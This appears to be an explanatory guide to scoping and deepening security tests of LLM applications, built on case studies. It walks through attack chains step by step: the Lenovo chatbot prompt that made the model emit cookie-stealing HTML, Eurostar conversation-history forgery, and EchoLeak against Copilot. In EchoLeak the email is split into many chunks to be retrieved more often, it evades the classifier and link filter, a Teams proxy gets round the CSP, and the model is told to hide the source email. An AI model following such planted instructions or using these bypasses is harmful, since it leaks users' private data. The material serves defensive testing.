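# How the scope and depth of security testing depend on the architecture of an LLM application

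## The parts of an LLM application and the terms of a security assessment

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses its output, such as a support chatbot on a shop's website, a tool that answers questions using a company's files, or an assistant that reads and sends a person's email. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008, defines a security assessment as the process of determining how effectively a system meets specific security objectives.

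Two applications built on the same model can need very different assessments. An attacker can do fairly little with a chatbot that can only produce text, but a good deal more if the model is connected to a customer database and an outgoing mail server. What the model can read, call and change therefore largely determines what a tester has to cover and how long the work takes.

### One request, from the user to the screen

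When a customer types a question about a late parcel into a shop's chat window, the shop's code puts the system prompt before the question and adds the earlier messages. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives with each conversation. If the application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the code also searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question, such as the shop's delivery policy, and adds those. The model receives all of this as one long text.

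The model's output is also text, and it may be the answer. If the developer has set up function calling, the output may instead be a structured request, such as one to look up an order number, which the application's code then executes. The code appends the result to the input text and runs the model again. In an agent, this loop can repeat many times, with the model choosing each call based on the previous result. The final output goes to a browser, an employee's screen, a database or another program.

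*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides LLM applications into three layers. The system shell is conventional code that handles interfaces, tool calls, retries and timeouts. Prompt orchestration assembles the text that the model receives. The inference core is the model itself, with its settings and built-in safety mechanisms. Ordinary software tests work well on the shell but need rethinking for prompt orchestration, where there is seldom one correct output to compare against. The core needs statistical evaluation because the same input can produce different outputs. The paper also points out that many faults arise between layers, as when a formatting error in the shell produces a bad prompt, which then produces a bad answer. Security testers have a further reason to examine the connections between layers, since an attacker's text passes through them.

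The attack surface of an application is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. In the parcel example, it includes the chat window, any field of the order record that a customer filled in, the delivery policy if outsiders can edit it, and the page that shows the answer. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, such as between a stranger's text and the company's database.

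### Instructions and data in one stream

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by getting text into the model's input that the model treats as an instruction.

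The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command first so that the database treats the user's entry only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to LLMs because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that a parser can enforce, and training has taught the model to follow instructions wherever they appear.

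Developers label the parts of the input with delimiters or with tags for the system, the user and the tool results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a likely reason. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models internally represent text that sounds like a trusted source much as they represent text that really comes from one, whatever its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

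Researchers can also measure the separation from outside, using only a model's outputs. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) does it with a small extra instruction that leaves a telltale word in the answer if the model carries it out. The instruction appears once in the part of the input meant for instructions and once in the part meant for data. The score is

separation = (cases where the word appears only in the first position) ÷ (all cases where it appears in the first position).

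If a model follows the extra instruction in 90 of 100 tasks when that instruction is placed among the instructions, the score is based on those 90 tasks. If the model ignores the same instruction in 45 of them when it is placed among the data, the score is 0.5. A model that separates instructions from data perfectly would score 1.

Studies disagree on how well training can make a model keep instructions and data separate. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI tools that screen job applications, calls fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) the strongest evidence available that separating them works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced a usable separation. They can both be right if training makes attacks fail more often but doesn't make the separation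 dependable. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures. Even if the proof holds, it covers only designs that don't enforce separation, and it doesn't rule out improvement.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves open whether instructions can be separated from data, and adds that separation would not be enough. An agent that obeyed no planted instruction could still copy a false account number from a planted document into a payment. It is therefore more useful for a tester to ask how often injection works in this application, and what an attacker gains when it does, than whether it is possible in principle.

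### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions that make the model depart from the developer's intent. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads, such as a document, an email or a tool result, and the attacker may never interact with the application. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV, instructing the recruiter's screening tool to approve it for interview.

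Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they observed, everyone had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They described how an attacker can plant text on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to an assistant that processes the inbox, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. They also found that text invisible to the user could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser.

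An assessment has to treat direct and indirect injection differently because the user's role differs. A user who injects directly is an attacker, usually seeking the company's secrets or other customers' data. In an indirect injection, the user is often the victim. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open community for software security, therefore tells testers to send attack text along the same route that untrusted content takes in production, including any filters. Typing the text into the chat window would leave that route untested.

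People use the term "prompt injection" differently, which can mislead a client. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term, reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. He uses "jailbreaking" for directly tricking a model into saying something embarrassing. He worries that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

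### Scope, depth and the kinds of assessment

Scope is which components, entry points, user roles and actions an assessment includes. Depth is how thoroughly the testers test each part in scope, including how many attempts they make, how skilled an attacker they simulate, how much access to internals they have and how much time they spend. The distinction long predates LLMs. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes coverage (breadth) from depth (rigour and level of detail), and gives each a basic, a focused and a comprehensive level. For example, in a basic examination of documents the assessor looks for obvious errors and omissions, while in a comprehensive one the assessor analyses them thoroughly enough to have significant grounds for confidence.

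Scope and depth vary independently. A firm can buy a shallow test of every feature or a month's work on one, and a report that gives only the total hours doesn't show which it got. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers of agents to set minimum coverage before they start, stating which layers they will test, to what depth and with how many attack inputs, and to report any category they left untested as a finding.

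The names of security testing services also indicate how deep the testing goes. A vulnerability scan is largely automatic and compares a system's software and responses with a database of known weaknesses. NIST's guide describes it as a fast way to find surface vulnerabilities, but one that produces many false alarms and does not show how several minor flaws combine into a serious one. In a penetration test, people mimic real attacks and exploit the flaws they find, which confirms that the flaws exist and shows how far an attacker could get by chaining them. A red-team exercise tests the organisation as well as the system. According to myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, it also examines how effectively the organisation can defend itself, and the attackers may use social engineering, which means deceiving staff.

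The equivalent of a scan for an LLM application is a run of stock attack prompts. This can be a sensible start, but stock prompts aren't written for the features of a particular application, such as a shop's refund function. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to tailor their attacks whenever the system goes beyond a standard chatbot, and gives the example of an attacker who persuades a car dealer's bot to quote a price. It uses "AI red teaming" to mean simulated attacks on AI systems, and its pages on the subject largely leave conventional penetration testing to other resources. A client who buys an "AI red team" may therefore get a set of prompt attacks but no test of the staff's response or the web server, so the contract should list the activities included.

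The depth of a test also depends on what the testers know beforehand. NCC Group, a security consultancy, distinguishes black-box from white-box testing by access to non-public information, typically source code, configuration and account credentials. It observes that clients agreed in theory that one should assume a knowledgeable adversary, but mostly bought black-box tests because these seemed more realistic. *Penetration testing*, advice from Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, warns that black-box work sharply raises the price, since testers charge by the day and must first discover what the client could have told them. NIST's guide notes that malicious attackers, by contrast, can take whatever time they need.

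For an LLM application, white-box access would mean access to the system prompt, the list of functions with their permissions, the retrieval settings and the logs. It seldom includes the model's internals, because most firms rent their model from a provider that runs it on its own servers. Even a tester with all of the firm's code then sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

That arrangement also determines the scope of the assessment. A firm that uses a hosted model typically cannot inspect the training data or change the training, and *ResumeShield* notes that it cannot apply defences that depend on retraining. Training is therefore out of scope, because the firm could not fix a flaw found there. The firm controls the system prompt, the documents, the functions, the permissions and the handling of output. The test still includes the model, because the attacks pass through it. OWASP AI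 Exchange recommends sending the attacks to the application's interface rather than to the bare model, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. If a firm fine-tunes a model itself, training is in scope because the firm chooses the data.

### What the model can reach

*LLMs in Applications*, by the security testing consultancy Include Security, sets aside attacks on training data and focuses mainly on what the model in a finished application can access. Its rule for planning a test is to assume that the user can read or do anything the model can.

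The user can send text to the model, and the model can reach certain data and functions. Nothing inside the model reliably stops the user's text from steering it, so the user can in some way reach the same data and functions unless a control outside the model prevents it. A line in the system prompt forbidding an action is not such a control. Include Security illustrates this with a support bot that resets other people's account tokens.

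An application should also distrust the model's output, because a user who can steer the model can pass text through it to any program that accepts the output. A web page that displays an answer without encoding it properly may run an attacker's script in the reader's browser, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. An application that copies the answer into a system command may let the attacker run commands on the server. For this reason, Include Security calls the model a two-way trust boundary and advises against using its output in system calls at all.

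The rule in the post covers the application's user, but indirect injection extends it to anyone who can write something the model will read. David C reaches this broader version when he equates the worst case of an injection with giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. He also cites a design principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose information it is processing. An assistant would then have only a stranger's privileges while reading a stranger's email.

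The rule is a planning assumption and does not prove that a flaw exists. If the application's code checks every function call against the user's own login, the model can do only what the user could already do, and the tester has to confirm that the check works. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing this without the model, by sending crafted calls directly to the layer that enforces access. This produces a definite result, which a conversation with a model seldom does.

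The number of hours an assessment needs depends on what the model can reach. Include Security would assign fewer hours to a component with minimal access, such as a bot that answers from public documents, and more to one whose model has wider capabilities. Too many hours bring diminishing returns, while too few leave test cases untried or give less assurance than the organisation needs. The post gives no figures, so a buyer can use it to compare quotations for two different features but not to judge what either should cost. Minimal access also means more than having few functions, because even a bot with no functions produces output that someone's browser displays.

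### The lethal trifecta

Reach is most dangerous when the model can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and has some way to send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a June 2025 post. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and if the model follows it, the model fetches the private data and sends it to the attacker. Moving data out to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. Willison points out that any web request can be used for this, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

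Removing any one of the three closes this route to theft. He says vendors have mostly fixed such flaws by shutting off the channel through which the data left. He distrusts products that claim to recognise the malicious text instead. In web security, a filter that catches 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade", because an attacker can rephrase and try again.

The trifecta is a reason to assess tools together when scoping a test. Two connectors that each pass a review can be unsafe in the same assistant if one reads private files and the other fetches web pages. A single tool may also combine all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that could read public issues, which anyone can write, open private repositories, and publish changes that exposed the private material.

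The trifecta test is narrower than its name suggests, since it covers only data theft. If an assistant can delete files or issue refunds, untrusted content is enough to make it do harm, even without an outgoing channel. A tester who checked only for the trifecta would pass an assistant that lacked that channel.

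## A support chatbot without tools: Lenovo's Lena

A support chatbot that cannot call functions or open private files has nothing confidential of its own to leak, but an attacker can still use its answers to target the browser that displays them. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the technology news site's researchers did this with Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and handled customer service on Lenovo's website. With one 400-character prompt, they made it leak session cookies. A session cookie is a short string that a website stores in a user's browser after login, and anyone who copies it can usually take over the session without a password. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) covered the report when it came out in August 2025.

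### From one prompt to a stolen session

The prompt began with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications, followed by an instruction to answer in several formats, including HTML (the language of web pages), in the order used by Lenovo's web server. The next instruction was to end the answer with the HTML for an image at a nonexistent address and a command for the browser to run when the image failed to load. That command sent the browser's cookies to the attacker's server. The prompt ended with an emphatic statement that the customer needed the image to make a decision.

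The model wrote the requested HTML into its answer. A developer could try to stop the attack by filtering what customers type, and Cybernews recommends limiting inputs to an allowed set of characters and a maximum length. A limit below 400 characters would have blocked this prompt, but an attacker can shorten the prompt, or describe the image in plain English and leave the model to write the code. An input filter therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

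Lenovo's server then saved the answer in the conversation history with the HTML intact. Cybernews advises firms to clean such content before they store it. Cleaning it at that stage protects every page that later loads the conversation, but a developer cannot always predict where the text will be used or which characters will be dangerous there.

The page that displayed the conversation had a cross-site scripting flaw, so the browser ran the saved HTML. Output encoding would have prevented this by replacing the characters that mark HTML with harmless equivalents, so that the browser showed the code as text instead of running it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends choosing the encoding according to where the output is going, since different characters are dangerous in a web page and a database query.

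Two further controls work in the browser even if the encoding fails. A content security policy, sent with the page, limits where the browser may load images from and which scripts it may run. A strict policy blocks commands written directly into the HTML, including the one used here. A site can also mark a cookie "HttpOnly", which hides it from scripts on the page. The stolen cookies cannot have had this mark, because the theft worked. The mark would not have been a complete defence, since a script that cannot read the cookie can still record keystrokes or send the reader to a fake login page.

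Up to this point the attacker had stolen only their own session cookies. The attacker then asked to speak to a person. When a support agent opened the chat, the agent's browser loaded the saved HTML and the command ran again, this time sending the agent's cookies. The control here is to encode the output in the staff console as well as in the customer's window, since staff have to read chats. Giving support accounts few permissions would limit what an attacker could do with a stolen session.

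Cybernews reports that it captured cookies and says an attacker could next log in as a support agent. The researchers also suggest that an attacker might have run system commands and reached other computers on the network, but they did not try this. Lenovo acknowledged a cross-site scripting flaw and said it had taken corrective action.

*From Prompt to Pwned* describes how the security firm Quarkslab followed a similar chain further in a client's live system. The client's chatbot also passed HTML through to the browser, and the session cookie lacked the HttpOnly flag. The testers needed a way to get their script in front of someone else, and found that each conversation had a predictable web address. The server never checked whether the person opening a conversation owned it. An administrator who clicked a link to the testers' conversation would give them a session that controlled the whole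 platform. Quarkslab considers validating and encoding the model's output the most important fix.

The attack did not require the model to read a cookie in either case, because the cookie was in the reader's browser. A tester who follows Include Security's planning rule and asks only what the model can reach would therefore miss this route, so the scope also has to include every place the model's output goes.

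### What to test

A tester can begin by listing the places where people read the chatbot's conversations, such as the customer's chat window, the support console, a supervisor's review page and any transcript the firm sends by email. For each one, they ask the model to repeat a harmless piece of HTML and check whether the browser displays it as text or renders it. If the model refuses, that doesn't show the page is safe, since a different wording may succeed. If the client can write a test message directly into the stored history, the tester can check the page without involving the model and get a definite answer.

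Some firms want their chatbot to produce HTML. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that the train operator had instructed its chatbot to write HTML so that it could link to help articles, and that the chat window displayed whatever the chatbot returned. A developer in this position can allow plain links to the firm's own site and strip out the rest. The tester then looks for gaps in the allowlist. Images deserve particular attention because they can leak data without any script. Quarkslab's testers saw that the model they were testing could put a summary of a patient's medical data into an image address, which the browser would send out when it requested the image. The attacker would first have to trick the patient into sending a prompt that made the model do this.

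Improper output handling has dropped to tenth in the OWASP (2026) list of the ten main risks to LLM applications, while excessive agency, or giving a model too much power to act, has risen to third. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* attributes that rise to the growing number of tools developers give models. The list ranks risks across all LLM applications, so its order is a poor guide to the risks of a chatbot without tools.

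The next test is for direct injection. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a model that refuses a request on the first turn may comply by the tenth. In a crescendo attack, the attacker reframes a forbidden request a little at a time, so that no single message looks alarming. Testers also need to repeat each attempt, because the model's output varies.

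A chatbot can also let users forge earlier messages in a conversation, which requires no persuasion. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found that Eurostar's chat page sent the whole conversation to the server with every message, but the server verified only the latest one. He could rewrite the earlier messages in his own browser, and the model received them as genuine. Typing into the chat window would not have revealed this, so testers should also edit the requests that the browser sends. The company running the chatbot can prevent this by keeping the history on its own server or by verifying every message in it.

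#### The system prompt

Donald used the same flaw to obtain Eurostar's system prompt. Testers often report such a disclosure as a finding in itself, but OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret. Attackers can work out most of its rules by watching how the chatbot responds, without seeing the exact wording. Some AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, publish system prompts for their own chatbots.

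Disclosure of the system prompt matters when the prompt contains something that gives an attacker access, such as a password or a database connection string, or when the developer relies on it to enforce a rule. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Knowing the limit would help a customer little if the bank's own code enforced it, but if only the model enforces it, the bank has a serious flaw whether or not the prompt leaks.

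The quickest test is therefore to read the system prompt, which a client can supply in minutes, and assume that an attacker will get it. Testers can also try to extract it through the chat to see how easily it leaks, but a password in the prompt isn't safe just because they fail. OWASP's 2026 edition renamed the category "hidden context exposure" and, as Real Python explains, widened it to any text that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back. In a support chatbot, this could include a customer's name and address if the shop's code adds them to the model's input.

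#### Separation, cost and statements

A tester needs two accounts to check whether one customer can reach another's conversation. The tester logs in to one account, requests a conversation that belongs to the other, and checks that the server refuses. The tester also types an unusual phrase in one account's session and tries to get the model to repeat it in the other's, in case the application mixes up their histories.

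Eurostar's server accepted arbitrary strings, such as "hello", as conversation identifiers. Donald saw how this could let an attacker plant a script in another customer's chat, but he did not try it. A developer of Promptfoo, an open-source tool for attacking LLM applications, notes on mldangelo.pages.dev that testing access between users would have been out of scope. The scope therefore left the most serious possibility unresolved. A firm that commissions a test can avoid this by giving the testers two accounts and permission to attack one from the other.

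Every answer from a public chatbot also costs its owner money, because providers generally charge by the amount of text. Testers check for limits on messages per user, message length, answer length and total spending. They should first agree with the client on a spending ceiling for the test, since a successful one runs up a real bill. OWASP calls this risk "unbounded consumption" and ranks it sixth in its 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Missing limits also help with other attacks. Quarkslab's testers could send a large number of prompts, which is how they noticed the model reproducing images.

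The chatbot speaks to customers in the firm's name, so the tester also tries to make it say things the firm could not accept. Only the firm can decide what those are. A pharmacy, for example, may worry most about dosage advice. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests judging a quoted price partly by whether it would be legally binding, taking any disclaimers into account. A program can search the answers for prices or phone numbers, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is defamatory or misleading. Testers should also include ordinary questions, to check that the filter doesn't block genuine customers.

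### What to leave out

Several tests that are essential for more capable applications do not apply here because they target features the chatbot lacks. A tester can omit each one after confirming from the code and configuration that the feature it targets is absent. Product descriptions are not reliable enough for this, because a chatbot sold as "answers only" may have an order lookup that someone added later.

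| Test | Why it can be left out | What would make it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents, emails or web pages | The model reads only the system prompt and the chat | File uploads, web access, or records that other people can edit |
| Misuse of function calls | The application executes nothing that the model writes | Any function, including one that only looks things up |
| Access rights in a document store, and planted documents | The application does not retrieve documents | A search over help pages or internal files |
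| Flaws in third-party plugins | The application has no plugins | The first plugin |
| Poisoned training data | The provider trains the model and the firm cannot change it | Fine-tuning by the firm |

A customer can still paste text containing hidden instructions into the chat. Because the chatbot has no functions to call, those instructions can do harm mainly through its answer, so the tests of output handling already cover most of that risk.

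### The website around the model

The table is not a reason to drop any of the conventional tests for a web application. McHire, a recruitment site used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees, had a chatbot called Olivia that collected applicants' details. *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, 2025) describes a review of the site that took a few hours. Carroll and Curry first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed. HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* credits the vendor, Paradox.ai, with securing the chatbot well. Carroll and Curry's simpler explanation was that Olivia seemed to choose from a list of preset replies.

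They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff and tried "123456" as both username and password. This logged them in as administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for one of the restaurant's test jobs and watched how the site fetched their application. The request identified the application by a number, about 64 million. When they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with a token for logging in to the site as that person. The server checked that they had logged in but not whether they were allowed to see the record. Testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Quarkslab's client had the same flaw.

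Carroll and Curry put the exposure at more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai replied in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information, and that the researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details. The number of people at risk was therefore probably well below 64 million, but neither account establishes the actual figure. Both sides agree on the flaws, which Paradox.ai fixed within about a day of the report on 30 June 2025.

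Paradox.ai admitted that none of its penetration tests had found the problem. It did not say what those tests covered, so the testers may have missed the flaw, or the staff site may not have been included. No one had logged in to the test account since 2019. A tester with a list of the firm's login pages and active accounts could have found the flaw quickly, but no amount of prompting Olivia would have revealed it. Krebs on Security (2025) questioned the vendor's claim that the oversight was an isolated incident, pointing to security breaches involving its employees in Vietnam. A test of the website would not cover those breaches either.

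A company that buys its chatbot from a vendor also has to work out who is supposed to test it. An article about McHire in Communications of the ACM quotes the observation that failures often occur when each party assumes the other will handle the matter. The buyer can ask the vendor for its latest test report and check whether the administrator's login, the staff console and the interfaces between them were in scope. If they were not, the buyer needs the vendor's permission to test them.

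### Whether bad text is a security finding

Testers disagree about how to treat a jailbreak that only produces an offensive or foolish answer, and the Eurostar case set off a public argument about it. The Promptfoo developer holds that a flaw is a vulnerability only if it crosses a security boundary, such as by exposing another user's data, and has been shown to cause harm. Most of Donald's findings do not meet this standard. Getting past the filters of a public help chatbot without tools only lets someone steer the model with different text, and all such models can be steered this way. The script in the chat window ran only in the attacker's own browser, a flaw called self-XSS. HackerOne, a platform through which firms pay for reported flaws, does not accept self-XSS unless it affects other accounts.

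Donald argues that prompts and filters should be treated as real security controls, so a bypass is worth reporting. He says an attacker could use the HTML flaw to put phishing links inside what looks like a genuine Eurostar answer. He accepts that the chatbot could do little at the time, and is more worried about it later handling personal data or account details. The Promptfoo developer objects that Eurostar had not built such a chatbot. That is a fair objection to the finding's severity, but a firm planning to add bookings would still want to know that its filter doesn't work.

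The OWASP AI Exchange counts more than crossed boundaries as failures. A chatbot fails the test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and offensive or misleading text can count as harm. The severity depends on the audience and, for dangerous information, on how easily people could find it elsewhere. Weapon instructions that anyone can look up are less severe than a false refund promise that a court might enforce.

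Part of the disagreement is about where to report such results. The Promptfoo developer considers Donald's conclusions reasonable for an internal security review but objects to publishing them as vulnerabilities. In a commissioned assessment, both sides could therefore accept a low-severity entry that records the jailbreak, what the model said and who could have seen it. The tester still has to find out who reads the transcripts before rating the finding low. Donald demonstrated only self-XSS at Eurostar, whereas at Lenovo a support agent opened the chat.

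## An assistant that retrieves documents: Microsoft 365 Copilot

A support chatbot without tools receives only its instructions and what the customer types. Once a developer connects it to a store of documents, anyone who can add a document to that store can give the model text without opening the chat. The store usually holds private files too, so the application has to control which passages each user may see. An assessment therefore has to cover the documents and the search as well as the conversation.

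Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's own data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists the sources Copilot can search, including the employee's mailbox and stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Microsoft Teams chat history. Ravia's team at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending an employee one email.

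### From a file to an answer

Most of the work in retrieval-augmented generation happens before anyone asks a question. During ingestion, the application collects documents, for example through uploads or a connector that copies a shared drive, and extracts their text. It then splits the text into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, because usually only one passage of a long document is relevant to a given question. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The application stores the vectors in an index, along with the text of the chunks and, if the developer has set this up, a record of who may read the source file.

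When an employee asks a question, the application converts that into a vector as well and gives every chunk a score:

score of a chunk = similarity(vector of the question, vector of the chunk).

A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever returns the few chunks with the highest scores. It can therefore match a question about time off for a new baby to a handbook passage headed "Parental leave", even though the two share no important words.

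Many systems then use a re-ranker, a second model that processes the question together with each candidate chunk and reorders the chunks by relevance. Finally, the application's code adds the remaining chunks to the prompt. The consulting firm McKinsey built its internal assistant, Lilli, this way. According to the technology news site The Stack, Lilli combines search by meaning with keyword search, passes the results through a re-ranker and a further relevance filter, and cites the source documents in its answer.

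The score measures how closely a chunk matches the question, regardless of who wrote it. Unless the developer adds a rule about sources, the system ranks a stranger's email about parental leave the same way it ranks the staff handbook.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security called its attack EchoLeak. The attacker has no account with the victim's organisation and so cannot use Copilot, which is open only to employees. *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), lists the attack's assumptions. The victim has Copilot switched on and occasionally asks it questions, and the attacker's email is plain text with no suspicious attachment, so the spam filter delivers it.

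The attacker first has to get Copilot to retrieve the email. A short email produces one vector, so Copilot will retrieve it only for questions close to that vector. Ravia describes a way around this called "RAG spraying". The researchers wrote one long email that the system would split into many chunks. Each section had a heading on a common workplace subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same malicious instructions below it. A question about any of these subjects could retrieve a chunk containing the whole attack.

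They had also considered a subtler method. Adding random characters to a text barely affects a language model's understanding of it but can change its embedding vector a lot. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. To use this method against Copilot, they would have needed to know its embedding model, which Microsoft does not disclose. The headings also worked well enough already.

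The email got past four defences: a classifier that screens incoming text for prompt injection, a filter that removes external links from answers, a content security policy, and the source citations that Copilot normally adds to its answers.

The classifier missed the email because the researchers addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Plenty of ordinary office email also gives its recipient instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch this one would probably block much of it too.

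The chunk that Copilot retrieved contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address on the attacker's server. The link filter should have removed that address from the answer. It recognised links in the usual form of Markdown, the simple markup many chatbots use to format their answers, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The victim still had to click the link. Browsers load images automatically, so the researchers removed the need for a click by having the model write an image in the same variant form.

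The content security policy blocked that request at first because it allowed images only from approved domains. The researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint had one, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Microsoft Teams didn't require an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

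Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, but the email contained an instruction never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, and the model left it out. Reddy and Gujral observe that the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no sign that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Reddy and Gujral describe the same events in more detail, but they rely on Aim's account and did not reproduce the attack.

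EchoLeak is "zero-click" in that the victim clicks nothing, but the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. Ravia says that questions on various topics retrieved it but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would have worked in ordinary use. The advance over earlier attacks was mainly that it needed no click. Willison regarded EchoLeak as an extended version of thefts already seen in a dozen products and as another instance of the lethal trifecta.

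#### What would have caught it

A tester can check two of the four defences without a model. For the link filter, the tester can submit every form of link and image that the chat window will display and see which ones get through. For the content security policy, the tester checks whether any service on an approved domain will fetch an address supplied by an outsider. Both tests give definite results, and either could have exposed a gap that EchoLeak needed. The classifier is harder to test because there are unlimited ways to phrase an instruction.

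Ravia identifies a different underlying fault, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the organisation caused the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. Reddy and Gujral propose keeping external email out of any prompt that also contains internal documents, or at least tagging it as having no authority. Excluding the email creates a firm boundary, which tagging does not, but it makes the assistant less useful to an employee asking about a client's email. Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

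As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a customer's administrator could have prevented the attack at the time. A firm that had commissioned a test of Copilot might have found the flaw but could only have reported it to Microsoft. The firm could still have reduced the possible loss by tightening the permissions on its files, since Copilot can read whatever the employee using it can read.

### Five layers to test

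The OWASP AI Exchange divides the penetration test of a retrieval system into five layers. Typing attack prompts into the chat window covers only part of that test, and many failures come from configuration errors that no prompt will reveal.

| Layer | What happens there | One concrete test |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The application collects files and extracts their text | Upload a document that refers to an image on the tester's server. A request from the company's network shows that a stranger's file can make its server contact other machines |
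| Indexing | The application splits the text, computes the vectors and stores them | Log in as an ordinary employee and try to add or alter a record in the index directly |
| Retrieval | The search selects chunks for a question | Send the same query with two users' credentials and compare the results with each user's rights in the source system |
| Prompt assembly | The code adds the chunks to the model's input | Plant a document with a forged author and date, then read the assembled prompt to see whether the forgery makes the text look official |
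| Output | The model answers and the page displays the answer | Plant a document that tells the model to include an image from the tester's server, ask a related question and check the server's log |

The output encoding tests from the previous case still apply at the last layer, but the harmful text now arrives in a document.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with a planted document in two stages. The tester first puts the document through the real ingestion process and confirms that the search returns it, then checks whether the model obeys it. If the document never reached the model, a harmless answer is not evidence of the model's resistance. The tester should also try documents that match the question only loosely, because a re-ranker may promote an unexpected chunk.

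The index should be protected like a copy of the documents. Even a backup that holds only vectors may be sensitive. OWASP AI Exchange suggests giving testers read access to the stored vectors to see how much of the original text they can reconstruct.

The attack on Copilot came in by email, but a large organisation may have dozens of sources feeding one index. The contract should list them, because the test covers only the routes that the testers use.

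### Access control without the model

An assistant like Copilot is supposed to show employees only files they can already open. The application usually keeps its own copy of each file's permissions in the index, and this copy can be wrong. For example, a connector may fail to import the permissions of a subfolder, or the index may still list someone who has left the team.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testing access permissions by querying the index directly with different users' credentials, without involving the model. A conversation with the assistant gives much weaker evidence. If a junior employee asks about the directors' salaries and gets no figures, the retriever may have correctly withheld the salary file. The file may also have ranked sixth in a search that passes only five chunks to the model, so a slightly different question could retrieve it. Or the model may have received the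 figures and left them out of its answer. The tester can't tell from the answer which of these happened, but a direct query shows which chunks were retrieved. A program can also compare different users' results for thousands of files, which would be slow and expensive through a chat window.

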